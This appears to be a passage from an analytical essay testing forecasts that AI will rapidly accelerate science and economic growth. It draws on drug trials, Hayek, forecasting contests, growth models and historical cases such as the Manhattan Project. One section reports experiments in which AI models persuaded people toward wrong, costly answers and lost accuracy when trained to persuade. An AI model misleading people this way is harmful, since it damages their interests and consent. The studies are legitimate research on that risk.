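For biology, he predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He reasons that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He argues that these discoveries depend more on talent than on slow experiments, because the same few people often make them, many began as small projects with little support, and many could have come years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that scientists adapted from a bacterial defence system. He writes that people had known of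 this system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes.

A better thinker might have saved several of the 25 years in this example, but hardly all of them. In 1987 scientists had only noticed some odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. In 2005 they discovered that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA. That discovery required sequence databases that had not existed in the 1980s. Experiments over the next few years showed that the system protects bacteria and revealed how it cuts DNA.

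By the speed-up formula, a tenfold acceleration is possible only if waiting and experiments take up less than a tenth of the time, or if AI reduces that time too. Amodei says that animal experiments can take months and human ones often take years, so his forecast depends on AI doing fewer, better and more parallel experiments. He seems to recognise this, since he is very sceptical of a century of progress in one year, because too much would have to go right the first time. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, because many projects can run side by side.

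A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably keep improving but that other factors will limit the effect. This answer works for speed. If thinking takes 90% of a project's time, going from a hundred times human thinking speed to infinite speed raises the project's overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 10 times. The answer works less well for quality of thought, because a much better mind might find a way to avoid an experiment that a slightly better one would still need.

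Amodei points out, as Kelly did not, that many clinical trials are long and large because the drugs barely work. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. A superintelligence that designed much better drugs would therefore make trials easier. Amodei thinks the COVID-19 vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months. But the interval between Moderna's doses and the median follow-up add up to almost three months, so regulators would have had to accept less evidence of safety. Some of the delay was procedural. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key FDA meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its results, possibly because the agency must give at least fifteen days' public notice.

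Amodei is optimistic about preventing Alzheimer's disease but thinks existing damage may be very hard to reverse. Prevention is better for patients, but testing it is slow because a trial has to follow healthy people until some of them would have become ill. The same problem applies to his prediction that human lifespans could double, and he concedes that people might achieve this within ten years without yet knowing it.

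His solution for ageing is a reliable biomarker, something doctors can measure now that predicts how a person will age. But a drug can improve a measurement and make the outcome worse, as the drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats and killed patients did. To check a biomarker, researchers have to compare it with how long people live. They could save decades by using blood samples stored from earlier studies, but those samples come from people who never took the drug being tested.

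### Proofs, materials and medicines

In mathematics, unlike ageing research, almost all of the work is thinking, so p is close to 1 and the speed-up is nearly as large as s. Checking can also be far easier than discovery. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five others. Nobody knew whether he was right until 1966, when a computer search found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this in a minute. Long proofs take more work to check, but a computer can check them if they are written in a suitable formal language.

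In 2026 AI systems settled several mathematical problems that had been open for decades. These successes are strong evidence that AI can do more than repeat what people already know. They are weaker evidence about what AI can do in medicine, because an AI can test and correct a mathematical idea thousands of times while a single cell culture grows.

Automated laboratories fall between the two. In 2023 a team in Berkeley, California, reported that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new. They attributed the mistake partly to errors in the software's analysis of the X-ray patterns. The robots made samples much faster, but the laboratory still lacked a reliable way to identify them.

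Drugs take even longer. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results of AI-discovered drugs and found that 80–90% had succeeded in phase 1, better than the historical average. In phase 2, where researchers look for signs that a drug works, about 40% had succeeded, close to the average. The second figure is very uncertain because only about ten drugs had got that far. Still, the two figures together are what we would expect if AI had become good at designing safe molecules before it became good at understanding diseases.

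The most advanced example at the time was rentosertib, a drug for a deadly lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target protein and to design the molecule. By its own account, the company reached a candidate drug in about 18 months and had to make fewer than 80 molecules, so the AI seems to have reduced the experiments needed as well as the thinking. Roughly four years later, in 2025, *Nature Medicine* published the results of a phase 2 trial with 71 patients. After twelve weeks, average lung capacity had risen by 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fallen by 20 in the placebo group. That is encouraging, but the trial was too small and too short to show whether patients live longer, and finding out will take years however the molecule was designed.

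## Social and economic problems: local knowledge, consent and bottlenecks

Engineers have known for more than a century how to drill wells and kill germs with chlorine. Yet the World Health Organization and UNICEF estimated that in 2022 only about 31% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had safe drinking water at home whenever they needed it. The economist Tyler Cowen uses the region's lack of clean water as an example in Patel's interview *Tyler Cowen*, recorded in 2024. When Patel asked why AI would not cause explosive growth, Cowen answered that the intelligence needed for clean water "is not scarce", but people still cannot easily provide the water.

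Ending Alzheimer's disease requires a discovery, but supplying clean water does not. Where people still lack clean water, something other than knowledge of the solution must be missing.

### What a village pump needs

Suppose a charity wants to give a village of 300 people a borehole with a handpump. Drilling costs $10,000, which the village does not have. Somebody has to know which wells run dry in March and who owns the land beside the track. The households have to agree on where the pump goes and what each of them will pay. Then, for twenty years, somebody has to collect the money, keep it safe and call a mechanic when a seal wears out. About a quarter of the handpumps in the region are out of order at any time, so this work often goes undone.

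The project therefore needs capital, local knowledge, agreement and institutions, and more intelligence would help with some of these more than others. More intelligence could reduce the capital required. If one borehole in three is dry, each working one costs $15,000 once the dry ones are counted. An AI system that studied rock maps and satellite images might cut the failures to one in twenty, which would lower the cost to about $10,500, but someone would still have to pay that.

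An AI system could also ask the villagers about their wells, keep the accounts, and notice within a day that the pump has stopped or that fees are missing. But it could not dismiss a dishonest treasurer unless people with authority in the village let it.

Agreement may be the hardest part because people's interests can conflict. If the pump lowers the water table under one farmer's field, the farmer loses and everyone else gains. A clever mediator might find a deal that suits everybody, such as free water for the farmer's cattle. But there may be no such deal, or people may not trust each other to keep it, and better reasoning would not fix either problem.

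According to the summary of a later podcast episode in *My excellent Conversation with Joe Studwell* (Cowen, 2026), state infrastructure projects in Africa decay while farmer-led irrigation thrives. One likely reason is that farmers know the land and lose their crops if the pump stops, while an official in the capital may lose nothing.

Cowen's example is weaker where experts are scarce. Plenty of people in the world know how to supply water, but a district with one engineer for 200 villages would still benefit from cheap AI advice on every phone. Rich countries have mostly solved the problem without superintelligence, so AI might also help simply by making poor countries richer.

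### Hayek and the planner

The economist Friedrich Hayek explained in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) why even a brilliant planner could not run an economy well from the centre. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Using resources well depends on facts about particular times and places, such as a ship that is about to sail half-empty.
2. Millions of people each know a few of these facts, which keep changing and which people seldom write down.
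3. A planner can reason only from the facts that reach the planner.
4. So people on the spot will often make better decisions than a planner who reasons better than they do.

Hayek thought prices let people act on each other's knowledge without collecting it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why the price rose.

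This argument doesn't depend on how intelligent the planner is, so it applies to a superintelligence in a data centre. But it assumes a single planner, far from the local conditions it needs to know about. An AI company could put a copy of its system in every workshop and on every farm, where it would see what the people there see. The AI Futures Project points out that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficiently an AI would have to learn to extract useful knowledge about society from them.

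Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to acquire local knowledge slowly. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so they think AI will have to learn separately in each industry, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. Privacy rules will limit how much copies of an AI can share. In his conversation with Patel, Erdil agreed that the world contains an enormous amount of detail that nobody can work out by reasoning alone. But he did not think this would prevent AI from transforming the economy, because a larger AI workforce could also collect more data. If he is right, Hayek's argument is a reason to expect delay and expense, but the amount of each would have to be estimated.

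Some facts stay hidden because people benefit from hiding them. Suppose the water committee charges each household whatever that household says water is worth to it. Every household then has a reason to name a low figure, and a superintelligence would learn little from the answers. For private taps, it could get honest answers by having the committee draw a price at random, connect only the households that offered at least that much, and charge them the random price instead of their offer. A household then gains nothing by lying. For a shared pump, however, economists have proved that no rule, even one designed by a superintelligence, can always make honesty in each household's interest, choose the best option and balance the budget all at once.

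### Can AI forecast politics better than people?

A planner who lacks some of the facts might still succeed by predicting what people will do. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI could do this meaningfully better than trained people, while the AI Futures Project thinks it possible. The answer depends on how close people's predictions already are to the best accuracy that chance allows.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, can illustrate such a limit. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a candidate truly has a 70% chance of winning, the best possible forecast is 70%, which scores 0.21 on average, and no amount of intelligence could improve on that. But if further research would reveal who is going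 to win, the best possible score is much lower. Nobody knows how many political events have outcomes that research could reveal and how many are truly uncertain.

In 2024, AI models were still clearly worse at forecasting than the best humans. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports scores on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions on which lower scores are better. The best human forecasters scored 0.096 and the general public scored about 0.121. The best AI models scored 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecasts on some of the questions and 0.136 when they could not.

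Two years later, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled people on ForecastBench (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

Metaculus, the forecasting site, runs a contest that comes closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, because it compares a team of bots with a team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

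| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is tiny. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Human professionals still took the top four individual places. Using more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the best ten.

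The prediction has held so far, because the bots have matched people but not overtaken them. If people are close to the limit, the bots' score should stay near zero. It rose by almost nineteen points between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and then by only one. This slowdown is consistent with a limit, but one season is too little to tell. A lead of several points sustained for a few seasons would show that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong.

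Some people think this has already happened. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of one company who said that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. Another founder said that his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them. Someone betting at fair odds with no special knowledge would have at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying their money that much. Luck is therefore a poor explanation if the bot was picked in advance, but a better one if it was the most successful of many thousands. A bot can also profit by reacting to news a minute before other bettors do, without seeing further ahead than a team of experts.

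Better forecasts could help the charity avoid villages whose water committees were likely to collapse, but the people in those villages would still have no water.

### Can AI talk people into things?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They specify "against their own interests" because many experiments measure something easier. In one set of tests, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after chatting with an AI. Others could give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

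A 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested persuasion with money at stake. More than 1,200 Americans took a quiz that paid for correct answers, and some of them chatted with a persuader who tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either another participant, who earned a bonus for succeeding, or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the aim was a wrong answer, which would cost the quiz taker money, human persuaders reduced accuracy by about 8 percentage points and the AI reduced it by about 15.

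Defenders of the prediction can point out that the human persuaders had no training and that the sums were small. The quiz takers also thought they were getting good advice, so they were trying to serve their own interests and failing. If "persuading people to act against their interests" covers only people who know they are harming themselves, the prediction is probably right, since humans rarely persuade people to do that either. But then the prediction isn't very reassuring, because victims of fraud also believe they are making a good decision.

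Also in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, so ordinary models were not yet as persuasive as they could be. The same methods tended to make the models less accurate. The experiment measured political opinions, which people can change without giving anything up, but the loss of accuracy matters for anyone who hopes AI will bring people to agree. Villagers who accept a pump because of false promises have not really consented to it, and they may stop paying when they find out.

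### Who sets the pace?

People who want to use a new technology can still take years to adopt it. Diffusion, the spread of a working technology into use, took decades for electricity and computers, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same for AI. They report that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They had earlier studied about fifty kinds of decision that organisations base on predictions about individuals, such as who might commit a crime or make an insurance claim, and found that most of the organisations used decades-old statistical methods.

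One reason for this caution is that errors can be hard to find before people rely on a system. A tool from the medical software company Epic seemed good at predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when its makers tested it, but it missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones will determine the pace of adoption. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any formal decision by their hospitals, and another in which the share of legal professionals who used AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In its forecast, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and it expects AI companies to adopt their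 own systems almost immediately.

Erdil gave Patel another reason to expect AI to spread quickly. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from electric motors, but every company already knows how to bring in a new worker, and even in a difficult job this might take only six months. Companies might be able to bring in an AI system the same way if it could do everything a remote employee does.

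Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, hears from executives at manufacturers, software firms, consultancies and banks that in almost every company, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times as productive, but the company as a whole has not. These are anecdotes, and executives may exaggerate, but the pattern is easy to explain. If three people in a company of 1,000 start doing the work of 300, the company has gained about 30% more labour. But if their projects all need approval from the same four lawyers, most of the extra work will have to wait.

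Individual access to AI may also change less than expected. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 7,137 office workers in 66 organisations. Those who used an AI assistant spent about two hours less on email each week, but the researchers found no wider change in which tasks people did. A simple assistant is much less capable than the agents Mollick's teams direct, so the result may reflect the limits of that product more than the limits of AI.

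Fast adopters of AI set the pace of change where they can take customers from slow adopters or bypass them. A software company that refuses to use AI may lose its business to one that does, and a patient can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without the hospital's permission. But the patient still needs the hospital for an operation, and a village with a slow water ministry can't switch to another. The AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligence could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. That might work on an undecided official but is less likely to work on one whose income depends on the red tape.

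Kapoor and colleagues believe that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will, and they have started a research organisation to study such bottlenecks. They object to some delays, such as those caused by people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, but they add that slowing down can give people time to shape how they use a technology.

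Some delays occur because people understand what AI offers and reject it. Cowen told Patel that he expects a "massive fight" with people who can see the benefits of AI but brought up their children for a different kind of world. An AI system could correct any factual mistakes these people had made, but it could not show that they were wrong to prefer the world they knew.

### How much does a bottleneck hold back?

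Cowen argues that when one input becomes abundant, the others limit growth more. Besiroglu and Erdil told Patel that they agree, but that this alone does not imply a particular growth rate. They want critics to estimate the size of the slow sector and how hard it is to compensate for it with more of everything else. They also ask what happens to workers whose jobs AI has taken over, since they could move to the remaining tasks.

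Cowen guesses that government, health care, education and charities make up half the American economy, and says they might take 30 years to use AI well. He expects AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth, but this does not follow from the first two figures. If half the economy grew by 40% a year and the other half by 2%, the whole would grow by 21% in the first year. Growth would then slow as the cheap products of the fast half took up a smaller share of spending, but how soon depends on numbers he does not give. Half a point a year would also make the economy only about 22% larger after 40 years than it would have been otherwise, which is too little to transform the entire world, as he implies it would.

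Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, do the calculation that they ask of others. Imagine an economy with ten equally important tasks and ten workers, one on each. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, then

output = 1 / (average of 1/x)

where x is the amount of work that goes into each task. At the start, every x is 1 and output is 1. Now suppose AI does nine of the tasks in unlimited amounts. For those tasks, 1/x falls to zero, so the average is 0.1 and output is 10. The nine workers who have lost their jobs can all move to the tenth task. That raises x there from 1 to 10, the average falls to 0.01, and output reaches 100.

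For a share f of tasks that AI can't do, the general formula is

gain in output = (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks AI can't do | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times | 102 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times | 2,150 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 400 times | 21,700 times |

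Each figure is a one-time gain, so its effect on the growth rate depends on how long the gain takes to arrive. Growth is explosive, meaning more than 30% a year, if a hundredfold gain arrives in less than about seventeen years or an eightfold gain in less than eight years.

The top row roughly describes Cowen's economy. If σ is 0.5, output quadruples over 30 years, which adds 4.7% a year to growth. Even if σ is zero, output doubles, which adds 2.3% a year. To get only half a percentage point a year, Cowen would have to assume that AI makes the automated half only a little more productive, or that few programmers will retrain as nurses. Both assumptions are plausible, and people could investigate them.

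The formula also has weaknesses that favour the critics. It assumes unlimited AI labour, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. Nobody knows the value of f, and their range for σ, about 0.45 to 0.87, comes from studies of how easily American businesses replace workers with machines. Those studies may be a poor guide to how well more software makes up for a shortage of nurses.

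People may insist that other people do some tasks, just as they watch human chess players although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this applies to between 5% and 10% of tasks and that σ is about 0.7, which would still allow output to grow several thousandfold. That result is hard to believe, and no economist has measured σ over anything like that range. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Erdil told Patel that regulation seemed the strongest of the objections they considered, and that he thought it reasonable to give it a 10% or 20% chance of preventing explosive growth.

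### O-rings and weak links

In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model of production, output is the product of the inputs, so a single failure can ruin the whole output. Kremer named the model after the rubber seal that failed in the cold and caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart in 1986. Patel raised the model as an objection to explosive growth, and Besiroglu replied that it is rather optimistic.

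The ten-task economy shows why. Suppose AI multiplies the work done on nine tasks, while the work done on the tenth stays the same and nobody moves to it. To keep the comparison fair, the product is scaled so that doubling all ten inputs doubles output.

| Work on nine of the ten tasks multiplied by | Output if inputs multiply | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 63 | 9.2 |
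| 1 million | 250,000 | 10 |

When ten equally weighted inputs multiply, doubling nine of them always raises output by 87%, however scarce the tenth is. Output can therefore grow without limit unless the tenth input is zero. When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, output is the reciprocal of the average of 1/x, where x is the amount of each input. If the tenth input is fixed at 1, it always contributes 0.1 to that average, so output can never exceed 10. With the tenth input fixed, output has a ceiling for any σ below 1.

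Besiroglu's reply works for inputs that can grow without limit, such as hours of work. In Kremer's own model, however, each factor measures how well someone does a task, and its maximum value is 1. If a rocket has ten parts and each works 90% of the time, a launch succeeds about 35% of the time. Perfecting nine parts raises this to 90%, and further work on those nine can't raise it any more. A company could still increase total output by building more rockets, but each launch would have at most a 90% chance of success until the tenth part improved.

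In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the stricter kind of bottleneck. They call the scarcest tasks "weak links" and credit Kremer with the idea, which may be why people often confuse the two models. In their model, even if every task but one becomes infinitely abundant, total output cannot exceed that of the remaining task. The early gains can therefore be small. If software makes up 2% of the economy and σ is 0.5, unlimited free software raises output by only about 2%.

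Jones and Tonetti then estimate how fast automation might go. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth speeds up for decades but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only because the last weak links have gone. They describe their results as preliminary, and they used an unusual source for part of their data, asking ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each year. But their forecast meets most of Erdil and Besiroglu's demand, since it includes a value for σ and a rate at which the bottlenecks disappear.

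That rate may matter more than the size of the bottleneck today. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a similar result. With σ at 0.5, output quadruples each time the share of tasks that AI can't do halves. Output grows by 32% a year if that share halves every five years, and by 7% a year if it halves every twenty. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, still expects the large gains to come late, because faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of the weak links.

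But figures for the whole economy don't settle Cowen's question about clean water. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15% of the world's people but produces only about 2% of its output, so the world economy could grow a hundredfold even if the village's pump stayed broken. The village can't have water unless someone does tasks such as collecting the fees or settling the dispute with the farmer, though these account for almost none of world output. A critic who thinks AI will not bring the village clean water should name such tasks and explain why neither AI nor more money would get them done.

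## What past cases of rapid technological progress show

Some poor countries have built waterworks, power stations and factories quickly, without waiting for a new discovery. South Korea doubled its output per person in 11 years, from 1966 to 1977. Britain, the first country to industrialise, took 58 years to do the same, from 1780 to 1838, according to figures the World Bank published in 1991.

People who expect AI to bring rapid change often mention South Korea's economic growth or the atomic bomb. Sceptics mention the long search for a cure for cancer, or the decades American factories took to get half their power from electric motors. To compare these cases, we need to ask the same questions about each: which inputs rose, which stayed scarce, whether people knew the mechanism at the start, and how long progress took.

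| Case | What rose | What stayed scarce | Did people know the mechanism? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's growth | Machines, factories, educated workers | New inventions | Yes, from other countries | 11 years to double output per person |
| Atomic bomb | Money, builders, scientists | Uranium-235 and plutonium | The physics, but not all of the engineering | 6½ years, about 3 at full scale |
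| American aircraft, 1940–44 | Orders, workers, floor space | Spare workers | Yes | 4 years to the peak |
| War on cancer | Research money | Knowledge of what makes cells cancerous | No | 20 years before death rates began to fall |
| Fusion power | Research money, for a time | A way to hold hot plasma cheaply | The reaction, but not a working power plant | About 75 years so far |
| Electric factories | Motors, cheap electricity | Suitable buildings | The motor, but not the best factory layout | About 40 years |
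| Industrial Revolution | Coal, machines, capital | Precise metalwork, at first | Only in part | About a century |

### Copying and building

South Korea's first large steelworks, at Pohang, shows how fast a country can copy existing technology. The World Bank had judged the project premature, but the government went ahead with Japanese money and engineers. Builders began work in April 1970 and finished the first stage in July 1973. They didn't have to invent a steelmaking process, because an Austrian company had been using the same one since 1952.

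The economist Alwyn Young estimated in 1995 that South Korea's output outside farming grew by 10.3% a year between 1966 and 1990. Only 1.7 percentage points came from getting more out of each worker and machine. The rest came from having more machines and more workers, many of them better educated. This supports Shulman and Karnofsky, who expect more labour and equipment to produce large results without any better kind of thinking.

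But this kind of growth slows as a country runs out of things to copy. Japan's economy grew by nearly 10% a year from the mid-1950s to 1973, about 4% a year until 1990, and only about 1% a year in the following decade. A superintelligence working at the frontier of science would have nobody to copy. A known method was also not enough by itself. Many other poor countries could have bought the steelmaking equipment that South Korea used, but most grew far more slowly.

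The atomic bomb was a new invention, but its physics was several years old when the American government decided to build one. Fehner and Gosling (2012), in *The Manhattan Project*, a history for the US Department of Energy, give these dates:

- **December 1938:** Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin.
- **August 1939:** Albert Einstein warns President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb may be possible.
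- **1942:** The United States decides on a full-scale programme.
- **2 December 1942:** Fermi's reactor in Chicago becomes self-sustaining.
- **16 July 1945:** The first bomb explodes in a test in New Mexico.

At its peak the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and by the end of the war it had spent $2.2 billion. Most of the work was industrial. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind the bomb designers needed, and no chemical process can separate it from the rest. Nobody had proven a method of separating it in quantity, so the project built plants for three different methods, as well as reactors to make plutonium as an alternative. As with the COVID-19 vaccine, people saved time by spending money to try several methods at once. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) calculates that about 80% of the money went on plants that produced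 uranium-235 and plutonium, and only 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. He also quotes the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who told Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

Faster thinking at Los Alamos would not have produced the uranium bomb sooner. Its designers had everything but the uranium ready by early May 1945, then waited until late July for enough of it. But better thinking could have saved time earlier. Many physicists had assumed that a bomb would need tons of uranium. In March 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about a pound of pure uranium-235 might be enough. Their figure was far too low, but it helped persuade the British government, and later the American one, to take the idea seriously. Doing the calculation in early 1939 might have saved a year.

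Germany's wartime nuclear research provides a rough comparison. Wellerstein writes that German scientists were not very far behind in their understanding, despite several mistakes, but that they never came close to an industrial programme. Understanding most of the mechanism was therefore of little use without factories.

American aircraft makers had a much easier problem, since they already knew how to build planes. When Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes in May 1940, the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity. In 1944 alone, the industry built about twice that number (Ilzetzki 2023, *Learning by Necessity*). From January 1942, working hours and factory floor space both grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of planes produced grew 3.5-fold. Output per unit of input therefore rose about 1.4-fold, or more if we allow for the planes getting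 bigger. By number of planes, roughly three-quarters of the growth came from extra inputs and a quarter from using them better.

The improvement in productivity is relevant to the argument about bottlenecks because the country was already near full employment and many plants were working close to their limits. Economists had long noticed that plants with more orders were more productive, but the military may have sent its orders to the best plants. Ilzetzki therefore looked at changes in orders caused by changes in strategy. When generals wanted more bombers, for example, bomber plants tended to get more orders whether or not they had become more efficient. He found that each additional 1% of demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent within a year, and by more in plants that started with less spare capacity. Managers replaced work done almost by hand with production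 lines, sent work out to other plants and reduced absenteeism.

This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that intelligent agents find ways around bottlenecks, though a gain of a third of a percent for each 1% of demand is far from removing them. The effort also depended on political consent, because government spending on goods and services rose from 9% of the economy to 44%, an increase few voters would accept in peacetime.

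### Money without a working design

In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer. He wanted the same concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon, according to the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971*. He signed the act that December, and some people hoped for a cure by 1976. The historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler says in Central Florida Public Media's *50 years ago this week President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act* (2021) that by about 1978 critics were calling the campaign a "medical Vietnam".

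The cancer researcher Craig Thompson thinks the Moon landing was the wrong comparison for curing cancer. In Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*, he points out that NASA already had all the physics it needed, whereas cancer researchers still don't understand all of the basic science. In 1971 they didn't know that normal human cells contain genes that can cause cancer when they go wrong. Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop made the key discovery in 1976, and optimists had expected a cure by that year.

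The American cancer death rate peaked in 1991 and had fallen by 34% by 2023, largely because of less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, according to The ASCO Post's *ACS Report Shows 5-Year Survival Rate for All Cancers Combined Has Reached 70%*. Even a known cause of cancer can take decades to remove. Researchers published strong evidence in 1950 that cigarettes cause lung cancer, but about 42% of American adults still smoked in 1965.

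Survival figures look even better. The Cancer Research Institute's *Cancer in 2026* (2026) reports that five-year survival, adjusted for other causes of death, rose from 49% in the mid-1970s to 70% for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. But earlier detection can raise this figure without extending anyone's life, a problem that death rates avoid. For example, a patient whose tumour will kill them at 70 counts as a five-year survivor if diagnosed at 64 but not if diagnosed at 67.

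The drug imatinib shows how much faster the work can go when researchers know what to attack. In 1960 scientists noticed an abnormal chromosome in patients with one kind of leukaemia, but they needed more than two decades to learn that it produces an overactive protein that makes blood cells multiply. Chemists then looked for a molecule that would block the protein. The first patient took imatinib in June 1998, and American regulators approved it in May 2001. Those three years of testing and review followed nearly forty years of other work, including finding the mechanism.

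The "war on cancer" was also a weaker test of what extra money can do than its name suggests. *The 50 years' war* (Brawley and Goldberg, 2021) reports that federal spending on cancer research rose from $500 million in 1972 to $6.5 billion in 2021, but after inflation it only about doubled. A forecaster who expects a thousandfold increase in research labour can fairly say that cancer research has never had one.

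Fusion is harder to reconcile with the view that knowing the principle is enough. By 1939 the physicist Hans Bethe had worked out how nuclear fusion powers the stars. Serious research on fusion power began around 1951, and in 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within twenty years. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel pellet hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and no fusion plant yet supplies the public with electricity.

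The hydrogen bomb uses much the same reactions as fusion power but took far less time to develop. Edward Teller had been trying to design one since the early 1940s without success. In early 1951 he and Stanislaw Ulam realised that they could use radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel, and the United States tested a device based on this idea on 1 November 1952. The bomb designers had a workable arrangement of parts in 1951, which fusion power still lacked. A bomb only has to work for an instant, whereas a power plant has to run for years without wrecking itself and sell electricity at a price people will pay.

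Supporters of fusion object that governments never paid for a fair attempt. An American plan from 1976 set out several budgets. The largest was supposed to lead to a demonstration plant by about 1990, and the smallest might never have led to one. From the 1980s, actual spending fell below even the smallest. Fusion may therefore be a case of too little funding rather than of adequate funding failing to produce results, though the planners may also have been too optimistic about what the larger budgets would achieve.

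### When the invention already works

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, and electric motors were soon on sale. But factories adopted them slowly, as the economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899 motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took about twenty more years for them to supply half.

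A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts down to each machine. Owners put machines close to the shafts and often built on several floors to keep the shafts short. At first, many replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which brought only modest savings. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. American manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of these motors.

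A superintelligence could probably have worked out the best layout for an electric factory in 1882, which might have saved architects and managers years of trial and error. But the owner of a sound steam-powered mill would still have had good reason to keep it until it wore out, and electricity was expensive until power companies grew. So only part of the forty-year delay was due to missing knowledge. AI software can avoid much of the wait for old buildings to be replaced when it does office work, but not when using it well requires a new factory.

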